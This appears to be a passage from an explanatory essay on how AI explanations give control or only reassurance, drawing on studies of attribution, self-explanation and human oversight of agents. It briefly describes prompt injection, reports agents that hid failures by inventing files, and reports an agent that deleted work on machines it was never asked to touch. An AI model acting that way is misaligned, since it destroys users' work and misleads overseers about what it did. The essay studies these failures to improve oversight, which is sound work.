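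A more practical objection is that quick, imperfect methods already help people. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that they sometimes do, but argue that better foundations would bring larger and more lasting gains. The experience of Hitachi ABB's engineers supports the objection, because they could test each lead from the SHAP scores on real wafers. Foundations matter more when an operator has no such test.

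Critics could point out that deep learning advanced by trial and error, with the theory following later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning engineers could track their progress by measuring their models' accuracy, whereas explanation research has no comparable measure. The lack of a measure is less of a problem for attempts to change a system. *AxBench* scores what a model writes after steering, and the test with grey squares measures accuracy after retraining, so both can reveal a method that doesn't work. But neither includes an operator who has to read the explanation and decide what to change.

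## Explanations of language models and agents

People who use a vendor's language model can usually change only the text it receives, such as its instructions or the documents it reads, because the vendor controls the weights. Suppose the radiologist's hospital also has a language model that answers questions about patients' records. A record may contain hundreds of sentences, so a score for every word would take longer to read than the record. An answer is also harder to summarise than a probability of pneumonia, because it can contain several claims from different sources. The model can also write its own explanation, which may read well even if it has little to do with how the model reached its answer.

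Summaries matter even more for agents, systems that use a language model to pursue a goal through many steps, such as searching files, running code and sending messages. Most people don't have time to check everything an agent does, so they rely on the plan it writes beforehand and the report it writes afterwards.

### Tracing an answer to sentences in the prompt

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the sentences in a document that led a language model to make a particular statement. The citations that chatbots add to their answers instead point to passages that support a statement. If the hospital's model misreads "no history of asthma" and reports that the patient has asthma, the misread sentence caused the claim even though no passage supports it.

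To find such sentences, the software repeatedly deletes a random half or so of the document. Let v be a list with a 1 for each sentence that stays and a 0 for each that goes, and let p(v) be the probability that the model would give its original answer after reading only the sentences that stay. The software converts each probability to log-odds:

g(v) = log( p(v) / (1 − p(v)) )

It then finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

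Σ_i ( g(v_i) − b − Σ_j w_j v_ij )² + λ Σ_j |w_j|

The first part is the same kind of fit as LIME's, except that all the altered copies count equally. The second part is a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, so only a few sentences get a score. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also reduces the number of runs needed, which grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter but only with the logarithm of the document's length. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. On three datasets, removing the sentences that ContextCite scored highest lowered the answer's probability at least as much as removing those chosen by rival methods, such as gradients.

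The scores can also improve answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3-8B, answer 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They then kept only the highest-scoring sentences for each answer and asked the model again. Average F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's short answer and the correct one, rose on both datasets. According to the researchers, a model sometimes identifies the right sentences but uses them incorrectly because of the other text around them. Removing that text can help in those cases, but not when the model relied on the wrong sentences. Both datasets surround the answer with a lot of irrelevant text, so the gain may be smaller for documents in which most of the text matters.

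Operators can also use attribution to decide what to delete. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page or document so that a model reading it will obey. ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each. In one apparent failure, a model refused to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a man who set himself on fire in protest against the Vietnam War. This attribution was reasonable, because the model refused to discuss the article even without the attack.

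The scores mislead when two sentences contain the same information. Suppose a record mentions an allergy twice, and the log-odds of the model's answer are +3 if it reads at least one of the sentences and −3 if it reads neither. Ignoring the penalty, the best fit gives each sentence a weight of 3. An operator would expect deleting one sentence to lower the answer's probability from 95% to 50%, but the probability doesn't change. Deleting both lowers it to 5%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend testing the fitted model on a few deletions that were not used to fit it. They also note that the method may find no source for a statement that the language model derived from its own earlier text. For example, the model may write that a man was born in 1990 and then work out from that sentence that he is 34.

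Deletion shows only what happens when a sentence is missing. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use an AI investigator that rewrites parts of a prompt to test possible causes. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B read a script with a function called randomNum(max, min) and claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters a and b. The model had apparently inferred the range from the parameter names instead of the arithmetic. A complete investigation costs one or two dollars and gives the operator a likely cause and an edit that works.

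Karvonen and colleagues then used thousands of such edits to test three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. Another AI model read a conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. One tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Since an operator can usually try the edit, the researchers see the result mainly as a warning about harder questions that no clean edit can answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

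### Predicting a model from its own explanation

A model's account of its reasoning could be useful even if it leaves out most of the computation, as long as it helps people predict what the model will do. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call this property of an explanation counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and tries to infer how the model would answer altered questions. In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly was hard to find too, but it said the opposite.

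The main measure is precision:

precision = (1/|C|) · Σ_x′ 1[ h(x′) = f(x′) ]

C is the set of altered questions whose answers a reader can infer from the explanation, h(x′) is the answer the reader infers, and f(x′) is the model's actual answer. The term in brackets is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 80%, where guessing would get about 50%. Scores were similar whether the models explained themselves before or after answering. Explanations that people found more plausible were no more precise, so training a model to write explanations people like may not make them more informative.

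Precision does not show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare predictions with and without the explanation:

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A is the share of predictions that are correct. If explanations raise A from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%, meaning that they close 30% of the gap to perfect prediction.

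Researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about topics such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the two cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. In 5% to 15% of cases, however, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for instance, chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that with equal numbers it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

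Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations were more helpful than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such knowledge when they trained models to predict the effects of prompt edits. Models trained on data about another model predicted its behaviour as well as it did itself after the same training. The two tests measure different things, so both results could be right. But it is too early to assume that a model knows why it gave an answer.

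People seem to gain much less from explanations than the AI models that Mayne and colleagues used as predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. AI judges in the same study gained far more, about 15 percentage points for a strong judge and 30 for a weak one. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time.

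The volunteers' notes suggest why the explanations helped so little. People predicted well when an explanation stated a rule that clearly applied to the new question, but they had to guess when the question changed a condition that the explanation did not mention. Some also abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One reasoned that since the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would say that police officers have a dangerous job.

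*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found an even wider gap between people and AI readers. People judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and got 50.2% right without explanations. They recognised 45.4% of the AI-written texts without explanations, and 42.4% to 44.9% with explanations from three standard methods. A language model in a participant's place got 76.4% right overall with ordinary explanations, perhaps because it could already recognise AI-written text. A developer who tests explanations only on AI readers could therefore greatly overestimate how much they help people.

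Most of these tests use questions with two possible answers. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer outputs in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Explanations helped readers predict how a model would summarise news, but worked much less well for medical suggestions. Asking for explanations can also make models less accurate, according to research cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), so a hospital should measure its model's accuracy with explanations switched on.

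### Text explanations and wrong answers

Predicting a model's next answer is only part of an operator's job. They also have to notice when the current answer is wrong, as in the earlier experiments with classifiers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with two kinds of problem. In the first, 100 students solved picture puzzles that required them to find the missing panel in a pattern. In the second, 80 students answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI's answer was right for six of the ten problems in each set. Participants corrected an error only if they rejected the AI's answer and also found the right one:

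| What participants saw with the AI's answer | Puzzles: right answers accepted | Puzzles: errors corrected | Law questions: right answers accepted | Law questions: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation written by an AI | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | – | – | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Nothing else | – | – | 62.5% | 27.5% |

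On the puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as those who read explanations. But the differences across all four types of AI support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and each group had only 20 people. The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI systems, which may have made different mistakes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that probabilities work better.

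The explanations helped much more on the law questions. Participants who read them accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so greater trust in the AI cannot explain both changes. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. The accuracy result was statistically significant. The paper reports the same test statistic for corrected errors as for accuracy, possibly by mistake, which makes the strength of the corrected-errors result harder to judge.

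Cohen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the format. Readers can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but they have to translate a written account of a picture puzzle back into shapes. This would fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can use them to check an answer. But the AI systems and the quality of the explanations also differed between the experiments. Even with the best support, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

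Source links and contradictions within an explanation may also help people notice errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. The answers came with supporting details, links to sources, both or neither. The details made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links increased reliance on right answers, though by less than the details did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the supporting details contradicted each other. Contradictions are a useful warning sign, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and better-written explanations would contain fewer.

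### Showing the reasoning step by step

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for displaying this reasoning, using 50 participants recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research in every format, and the researchers kept only those it got right in all six. They then put a single error into some of the reasoning and asked participants to find it.

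| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on sound reasoning | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Reasoning behind the most common of several answers | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
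| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

The plan was the most popular format, but participants found far more of the errors when they were shown plain step-by-step reasoning. They most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for pinpointing errors, even though it produced the most false alarms. A company that asked users which display they preferred could therefore pick one that makes errors harder to find.

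The main text reports no significance tests, and some of the gaps are small. Each person checked each format once, with or without an error, so the difference in false alarms between plain reasoning and the plan probably amounts to about three people. The gap in how many errors they located is much larger. The formats also differed in length and wording, so the plan itself may not have caused the problem. Participants looked for a known kind of mistake in a few written steps, and did not have to decide whether an agent had done what its plan described.

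### Plans and reports from agents

An agent's report can mislead an overseer by leaving things out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on agents that ran into obstacles and hid their failure, for example by making up a file or substituting another source for one they could not reach. Someone who reads only the report has no reason to ask about a missing file.

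The instructions an agent receives can cause such problems. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, a model invented a file name when it used a software tool. The investigator traced this to an instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Whoever wrote the instruction presumably wanted tidy output, but it also kept the model from reporting the missing file.

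The consequences can be serious when an agent can act. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it didn't get everything quite right with ChatGPT Work launch*, GPT-5.6 Sol could not find the virtual machines it was looking for and substituted three others without asking the user. It stopped programs running on them and deleted working files, and did not acknowledge that work might have been lost until the user objected. OpenAI said that instructions emphasising persistence can make such behaviour more pronounced. An operator can respond by removing those instructions or requiring approval before the agent deletes anything, but neither guarantees that the agent will ask in every new situation.

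Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs will not be enough for people who oversee agents. The overseer has to pursue their own goal while judging each request for approval, following a plan with many steps and anticipating what could go wrong. Agents produce text faster than anyone can review it, and people who receive constant requests stop reading them closely. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

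They also argue that overseeing automated systems weakens the skills it requires. This extends the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less practice people get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. An explanation is of little use to someone who no longer knows the work well enough to judge it. Training agents could make the problem worse if a company treats approval as a sign of success, because it may reward them for confident summaries and simple plans that tired people approve quickly.

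Their proposals concern both the agent and the overseer's job:

- The agent should group related actions so that the overseer can review them together, and ask for approval only where a decision needs human judgement.
- Overseers should record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and should regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- The organisation should plant known errors to check whether overseers catch them, and should give them breaks if they don't.
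- Someone should compare the agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions.
- The person who approves the work should not be someone who benefits from its approval.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for someone to assess, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often during a long task. Their evidence that skills decline is weaker, since much of it is recent and concerns other uses of AI, such as essay writing. They also have not tested their proposals in combination on people who oversee agents, and in the heart-sound trial, physicians who had to form their own view first did no better. Comparing an agent's reports with its logs depends less on the overseer's alertness, and software can do much of it. It is also the most direct way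 to find an obstacle that the agent did not mention, provided that the log is complete and the agent cannot alter it.

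## How explanations reassure without giving control

An overseer who reads only an agent's report can feel well informed and still miss a serious failure. Explanations of classifiers can reassure people in the same way, and some have done so without containing any information.

### Empty reasons

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues approached 120 people at a library copying machine and asked to go first. They gave some people no reason, told others that they were in a rush, and told the rest "because I have to make copies", which applies to anyone using the machine. When the researcher had only five pages, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one. People were less easily satisfied when the request was more inconvenient. Langer and colleagues proposed that people consider a reason carefully only if something prompts them to. Near the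 end of a long shift, an operator may also see accepting one more output as a small favour, even if a patient's treatment depends on it.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in a meal-planning app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." A third was told that the app used the mother's age, weight and height to calculate her calorie needs, and how certain each recommendation was.

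| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so participants had no algorithm to understand or steer. The groups were so small that the researchers ran no significance tests. The empty explanations also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, and some people may have chosen the salad because of that promise.

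A larger study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), measured what people learned as well as how they felt. Its 189 participants practised choosing the best age to claim Social Security, the US state pension, which pays more per month to those who claim later. They all worked through ten cases and saw the right answers. One group also read useful explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger payments. Another group read explanations that only restated the answer.

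In ten further cases without help, people who had read useful explanations were wrong by 2.5 years on average, compared with 2.9 years for those who had read none and 3.1 for those who had read empty ones. The difference between the useful-explanation and empty-explanation groups was statistically significant, but both groups were equally satisfied with the software agent that had explained the answers.

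Adding an explanation doesn't always reassure people. In the same study, people with empty explanations were no more satisfied with their practice than people with none, which is evidence against a general placebo effect. Trust scores did rise above a baseline in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), whether people saw rules, charts or text. But when Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones, fewer people followed the AI if it gave plausible but bogus explanations. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), only one kind of explanation made people rely on the AI significantly more, and the effect disappeared when the display hid key inputs.

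### A sensible account of bad data

An explanation can describe a model's calculation accurately and still make a bad output sound reasonable. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers and judged how far off each forecast was. They were right 45.0% of the time with SHAP scores and the model's overall accuracy figures, 47.9% when they also had a written explanation, and 45.8% when that explanation belonged to a different week. These differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 out of 5 to 3.95 with the right week's explanation and to 3.90 with the wrong week's, although the increase to 3.90 narrowly missed statistical significance.

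The researchers then corrupted the inputs, making past electricity use look too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without written explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the corrupted figures, and Lukassen and colleagues suspect that this made strange forecasts seem normal. The result may not apply to people, since human and AI readers have responded quite differently to explanations in other experiments.

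### Highlights that look right or wrong

Explanations that look like nonsense tend to reduce confidence. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students watched a simulated system label 40 pictures of cats and dogs with either 95% or 70% accuracy. Some saw highlights on telling features such as eyes and ears, some saw them on the background or nondescript patches of fur, and some saw none. The students then predicted whether the system would label 50 new pictures correctly.

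Students who had seen the meaningless highlights expected more mistakes than the others, whichever accuracy they had observed. Those who had seen sensible highlights expected no fewer mistakes than those who had seen none. The suspicion was reasonable, because a network that recognises dogs by the lawn behind them may fail indoors. But the researchers had drawn the highlights by hand, so the students were reacting only to how sensible the highlights looked. People could fail to suspect a faulty network if its heat map happened to fall on the dog's face.

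*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports a similar pattern for three classifiers with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. Explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any of them. For the 76% classifier, random explanations lowered trust and more faithful ones left it unchanged. For the 97% classifier, both kinds lowered trust.

### The feeling of understanding

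Many people think they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after finding that people rated their own understanding lower once they had tried to explain something. The illusion is stronger for mechanisms than for facts, procedures or stories. One likely cause is that people who can name the main parts of a system assume they also know how the parts work together. A ranking of a black-box system's inputs names them but doesn't show how the system combines them.

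*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion in people who used SHAP scores. In the online study, 107 people played private lenders and saw loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing which inputs mattered more than others and 7 meant also knowing how much each value counted and how the inputs might interact. They then explored a table shaded by SHAP score, wrote down how the model worked, took a test on its predictions and saw their marks.

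| Stage | Average rating of own understanding |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.63 |
| After seeing their marks | 3.64 |

Participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight test questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their ratings of their own understanding fell sharply only when they saw their scores. In ordinary work, nobody tests an operator's understanding of how a system behaves, so the false confidence could last. In a second study, 40 people spent longer on the tasks with a moderator present, and writing an explanation was enough to lower their average rating from 4.60 to 3.95.

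Everyone saw the SHAP scores before taking the test, so neither study can show whether the scores improved understanding. Both studies do show that people's ratings were a poor guide to how well they could predict the model's behaviour.

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) warns that the illusion also leads people to draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. The doctor makes this kind of mistake when she sees a score of +0.20 for blood pressure and concludes that a slightly lower pressure would reduce the estimated risk.

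A questionnaire about trust can fail to show whether people feel they understand a system. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), people who saw heat maps trusted the system less than people who saw bar charts, but felt better able to predict what it would do.

### Data scientists and their tools

Professionals can also trust explanations too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Some had SHAP plots, and others had a readable model with one curve per input. Both groups saw importance rankings, response curves and explanations of single outputs.

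The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

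Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but just as willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Roughly half could not explain what the scores on the charts meant, and at most 5.6% described them accurately.

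Unlike a radiologist, a data scientist can usually repair the data or retrain the model. The charts contained evidence of at least some of the faults, but most participants did not use it. Those with more machine learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model, so training may help.

### An accurate summary without race

People can also read a summary correctly and still get the wrong idea of the model. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) demonstrated this with a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which inputs such a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and were most in favour of earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the inputs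 the students wanted.

They measured the fidelity of a summary g to a model f as the share of cases in which the two agree:

fidelity = P( g(x) = f(x) )

A summary can have 100% fidelity without including any input the model uses, because one input can stand in for another that always has the same value, as with the two furnace sensors. Real inputs rarely match so exactly, but several together can often stand in for race.

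Lakkaraju and Bastani produced three summaries of the bail model. They showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of the summaries, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
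| Summary with none of these four inputs | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups were very large. The students had even been told that the summaries described correlations, not causes. A court that wanted to stop the model from using race would find nothing about race in the last summary. That summary could also stop matching the model in a place where the inputs it mentions were less closely related to race and gender.

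Six other students could explore the model by asking for different summaries, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Being able to explore a model protects people only if they think to ask about the right input. Developers can also manipulate attribution methods to give a misleading picture of a model.

### When reassurance can be justified

More confidence is good when it leads people to accept more of a good system's outputs. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) describe a case where added trust may have been deserved. They asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists to interpret 20 recordings of the heart's electrical activity with help from a simulated AI, whose diagnoses were right 70% of the time, well above the doctors' own average. The residents trusted AI more at the end than at the start, while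 the specialists' trust did not change significantly. However, 40% of the AI's explanations were wrong or partly irrelevant, and the doctors did not rate these significantly lower than the correct ones. No doctors worked without explanations for comparison, so the residents may have gained trust mainly from the diagnoses.

To defend reassurance on these grounds, a hospital has to know from confirmed diagnoses that its network is better than its staff, and keep checking. It also has to make sure staff become more cautious if the network gets worse, which did not happen with the corrupted electricity data.

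Explanations can also make people trust a bad system less, as Smith-Renner and colleagues found with their weak email classifier. This is useful only if trust falls more for bad systems than for good ones, so readers must be able to recognise a system's fault from its explanation. The law students recognised the bail model's fault when the summary showed race and gender. But meaningless highlights lowered expectations of the accurate cat-and-dog system as well as the poor one. People also have to act on their doubts, but the data scientists who saw rearranged charts were still willing to deploy the model.

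Some explanations are not meant to give their readers control. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that an empty explanation can be enough for someone who only wants a sanity check. A patient, for example, may want to hear that a recommended drug treats their illness without learning the chemistry. This is reasonable if none of the patient's decisions depend on the details and someone competent is checking the recommendations. The person doing the checking still needs informative explanations, which the paper also recommends for people who oversee important tasks.

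An explanation might also serve accountability. A heat map in a patient's file could help an inspector challenge a diagnosis later, even if it did not help the radiologist at the time. The explanation would have to reflect the model accurately on the point in dispute, and the inspector would need the means to test it and the power to order a change. The most trusted summary of the bail model would fail the first requirement, because an inspector looking for racial bias would see no mention of race.

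*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that people sometimes have to trust a system because nobody can explain it to them. That can be sensible if they have other evidence that the system works, such as a long record of confirmed results. But the paper also warns that if people come to trust a language model because of its facile explanations, they may demand fewer explanations from it in future.

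## Experiments that separate control from reassurance

Suppose a hospital adds heat maps to its pneumonia network, and its radiologists become more confident and slightly more accurate. The maps may have helped them spot the network's mistakes, or may only have encouraged them to accept more of its outputs, most of which were right anyway. Experiments usually compare people who get an explanation with people who get none, and the results are often consistent with either possibility. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies used only this comparison.

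### Four kinds of help, with and without a lever

A better experiment would randomly assign operators to four groups:

- no explanation, only the system's output;
- a true explanation;
- a sham explanation that looks the same but carries no information about the case;
- direct access to the system, so that operators can run altered cases themselves.

The sham group shows how much of the effect comes from having any explanation, whatever its content. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites research in which meaningless numbers led even AI experts to trust a system too much. To make shams, researchers can shuffle the true explanations so that none stays with its own case, as Lukassen and colleagues did. With heat maps, though, a map from another patient may highlight an empty corner of the X-ray, and people become suspicious of nonsensical highlights.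 Researchers could swap maps only between similar X-rays, then check that people who see the maps without the X-rays can't pick out the shams.

A sham explanation can make operators do worse by pointing them to the wrong place. The true explanation has therefore not helped if operators who receive it do better than those given the sham but no better than those given no explanation. The group with direct access should get the same amount of time as the others. If that group does best, operators could have found what they needed in that time, and the explanation left it out.

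Half of each group should also be able to intervene, for example by overriding outputs and deciding which images the network handles. The other half should see the same screens but be unable to change anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes monitoring, which requires knowledge, from intervention, which requires causal influence. If participants who can't intervene feel more in control after reading an explanation, that feeling is reassurance by definition. Researchers can also ask these participants what they would have changed, make the change later and see whether it works.

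| Comparison | If the explanation gives control | If it only reassures |
|---|---|---|
| True and sham, with a lever | Operators with the true one detect errors better and reach more targets | They perform equally well |
| True and none, with a lever | Confidence and performance both rise | Only confidence rises |
| Sham and none | Performance does not rise | Confidence rises as much as with the true explanation |
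| Lever and no lever | The true explanation helps people reach targets only if they have a lever | People feel more in control even without a lever |

Results may be mixed. For example, an explanation might help radiologists override single outputs but not help them reduce false alarms across a ward. If giving operators a way to adjust the system improves results equally with and without an explanation, the improvement comes from the adjustments rather than the explanation, as it did when people taught a classifier to sort emails.

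### What to measure

Researchers first have to decide what operators should be able to do with the explanation. Mansi and colleagues' catalogue of 60 actions can help them choose.

Suppose operators have to reduce false alarms on images from portable scanners from 12% to 5%. Researchers can count how many operators get within one percentage point of that target, or measure how much of the 7-point gap each one closes. They also have to check for side effects, such as more missed pneumonia on those images or more errors in other wards. Bhalla and colleagues checked for side effects in language models by testing whether steered text still made sense.

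Researchers can test transfer by taking the explanations away and giving operators images from a new scanner. Operators who have learned how the network behaves should still do better than those who have only learned to follow the highlights.

The last measure is the gap between confidence and performance:

gap = average stated chance of being right − share of decisions that were right

If an explanation raises operators' stated confidence from 80% to 90% but their accuracy only from 82% to 83%, they go from 2 points underconfident to 7 points overconfident. Most of the added confidence is reassurance, because accuracy rose by only one point.

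### Measuring discrimination

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Imagine that every output strikes the operator as more or less suspicious, and that wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average. The operator overrides any output that passes some threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains. Researchers estimate it and the threshold c from override rates:

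d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ · ( z(H) + z(F) )

H is the share of wrong outputs that the operator overrides, and F is the share of right outputs they override. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.1) = −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the operator can't tell right outputs from wrong ones, and a higher c means they are more reluctant to override.

Suppose a system gives 200 outputs, 40 of them wrong, and the operator always finds the right answer after overriding a wrong output:

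| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, out of 40 | 20 | 28 | 12 |
| Right outputs overridden, out of 160 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 86% | 83% |
| H | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0375 |
| z(H) | 0 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −1.28 | −1.78 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.81 | 1.26 |
| c | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1.15 |

Without an explanation, the operator corrects 20 wrong outputs and accepts 144 right ones, so accuracy is 164/200 = 82%. With explanation A, the operator catches eight more errors without rejecting any more right outputs, and d′ rises by about half a standard deviation.

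B also raises accuracy, but only because the operator overrides less often, keeping ten more right outputs and missing eight more errors, a net gain of two correct decisions in 200. The operator is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and the hospital could probably have got the same result by asking staff to override less. If 80 of the 200 outputs were wrong and the operator overrode right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, B would lower accuracy from 74% to 70%, while A would raise it to 82%.

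How readily an operator should override depends on how common errors are and what they cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the best threshold as

β* = [ Pr(right) / Pr(wrong) ] · (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)

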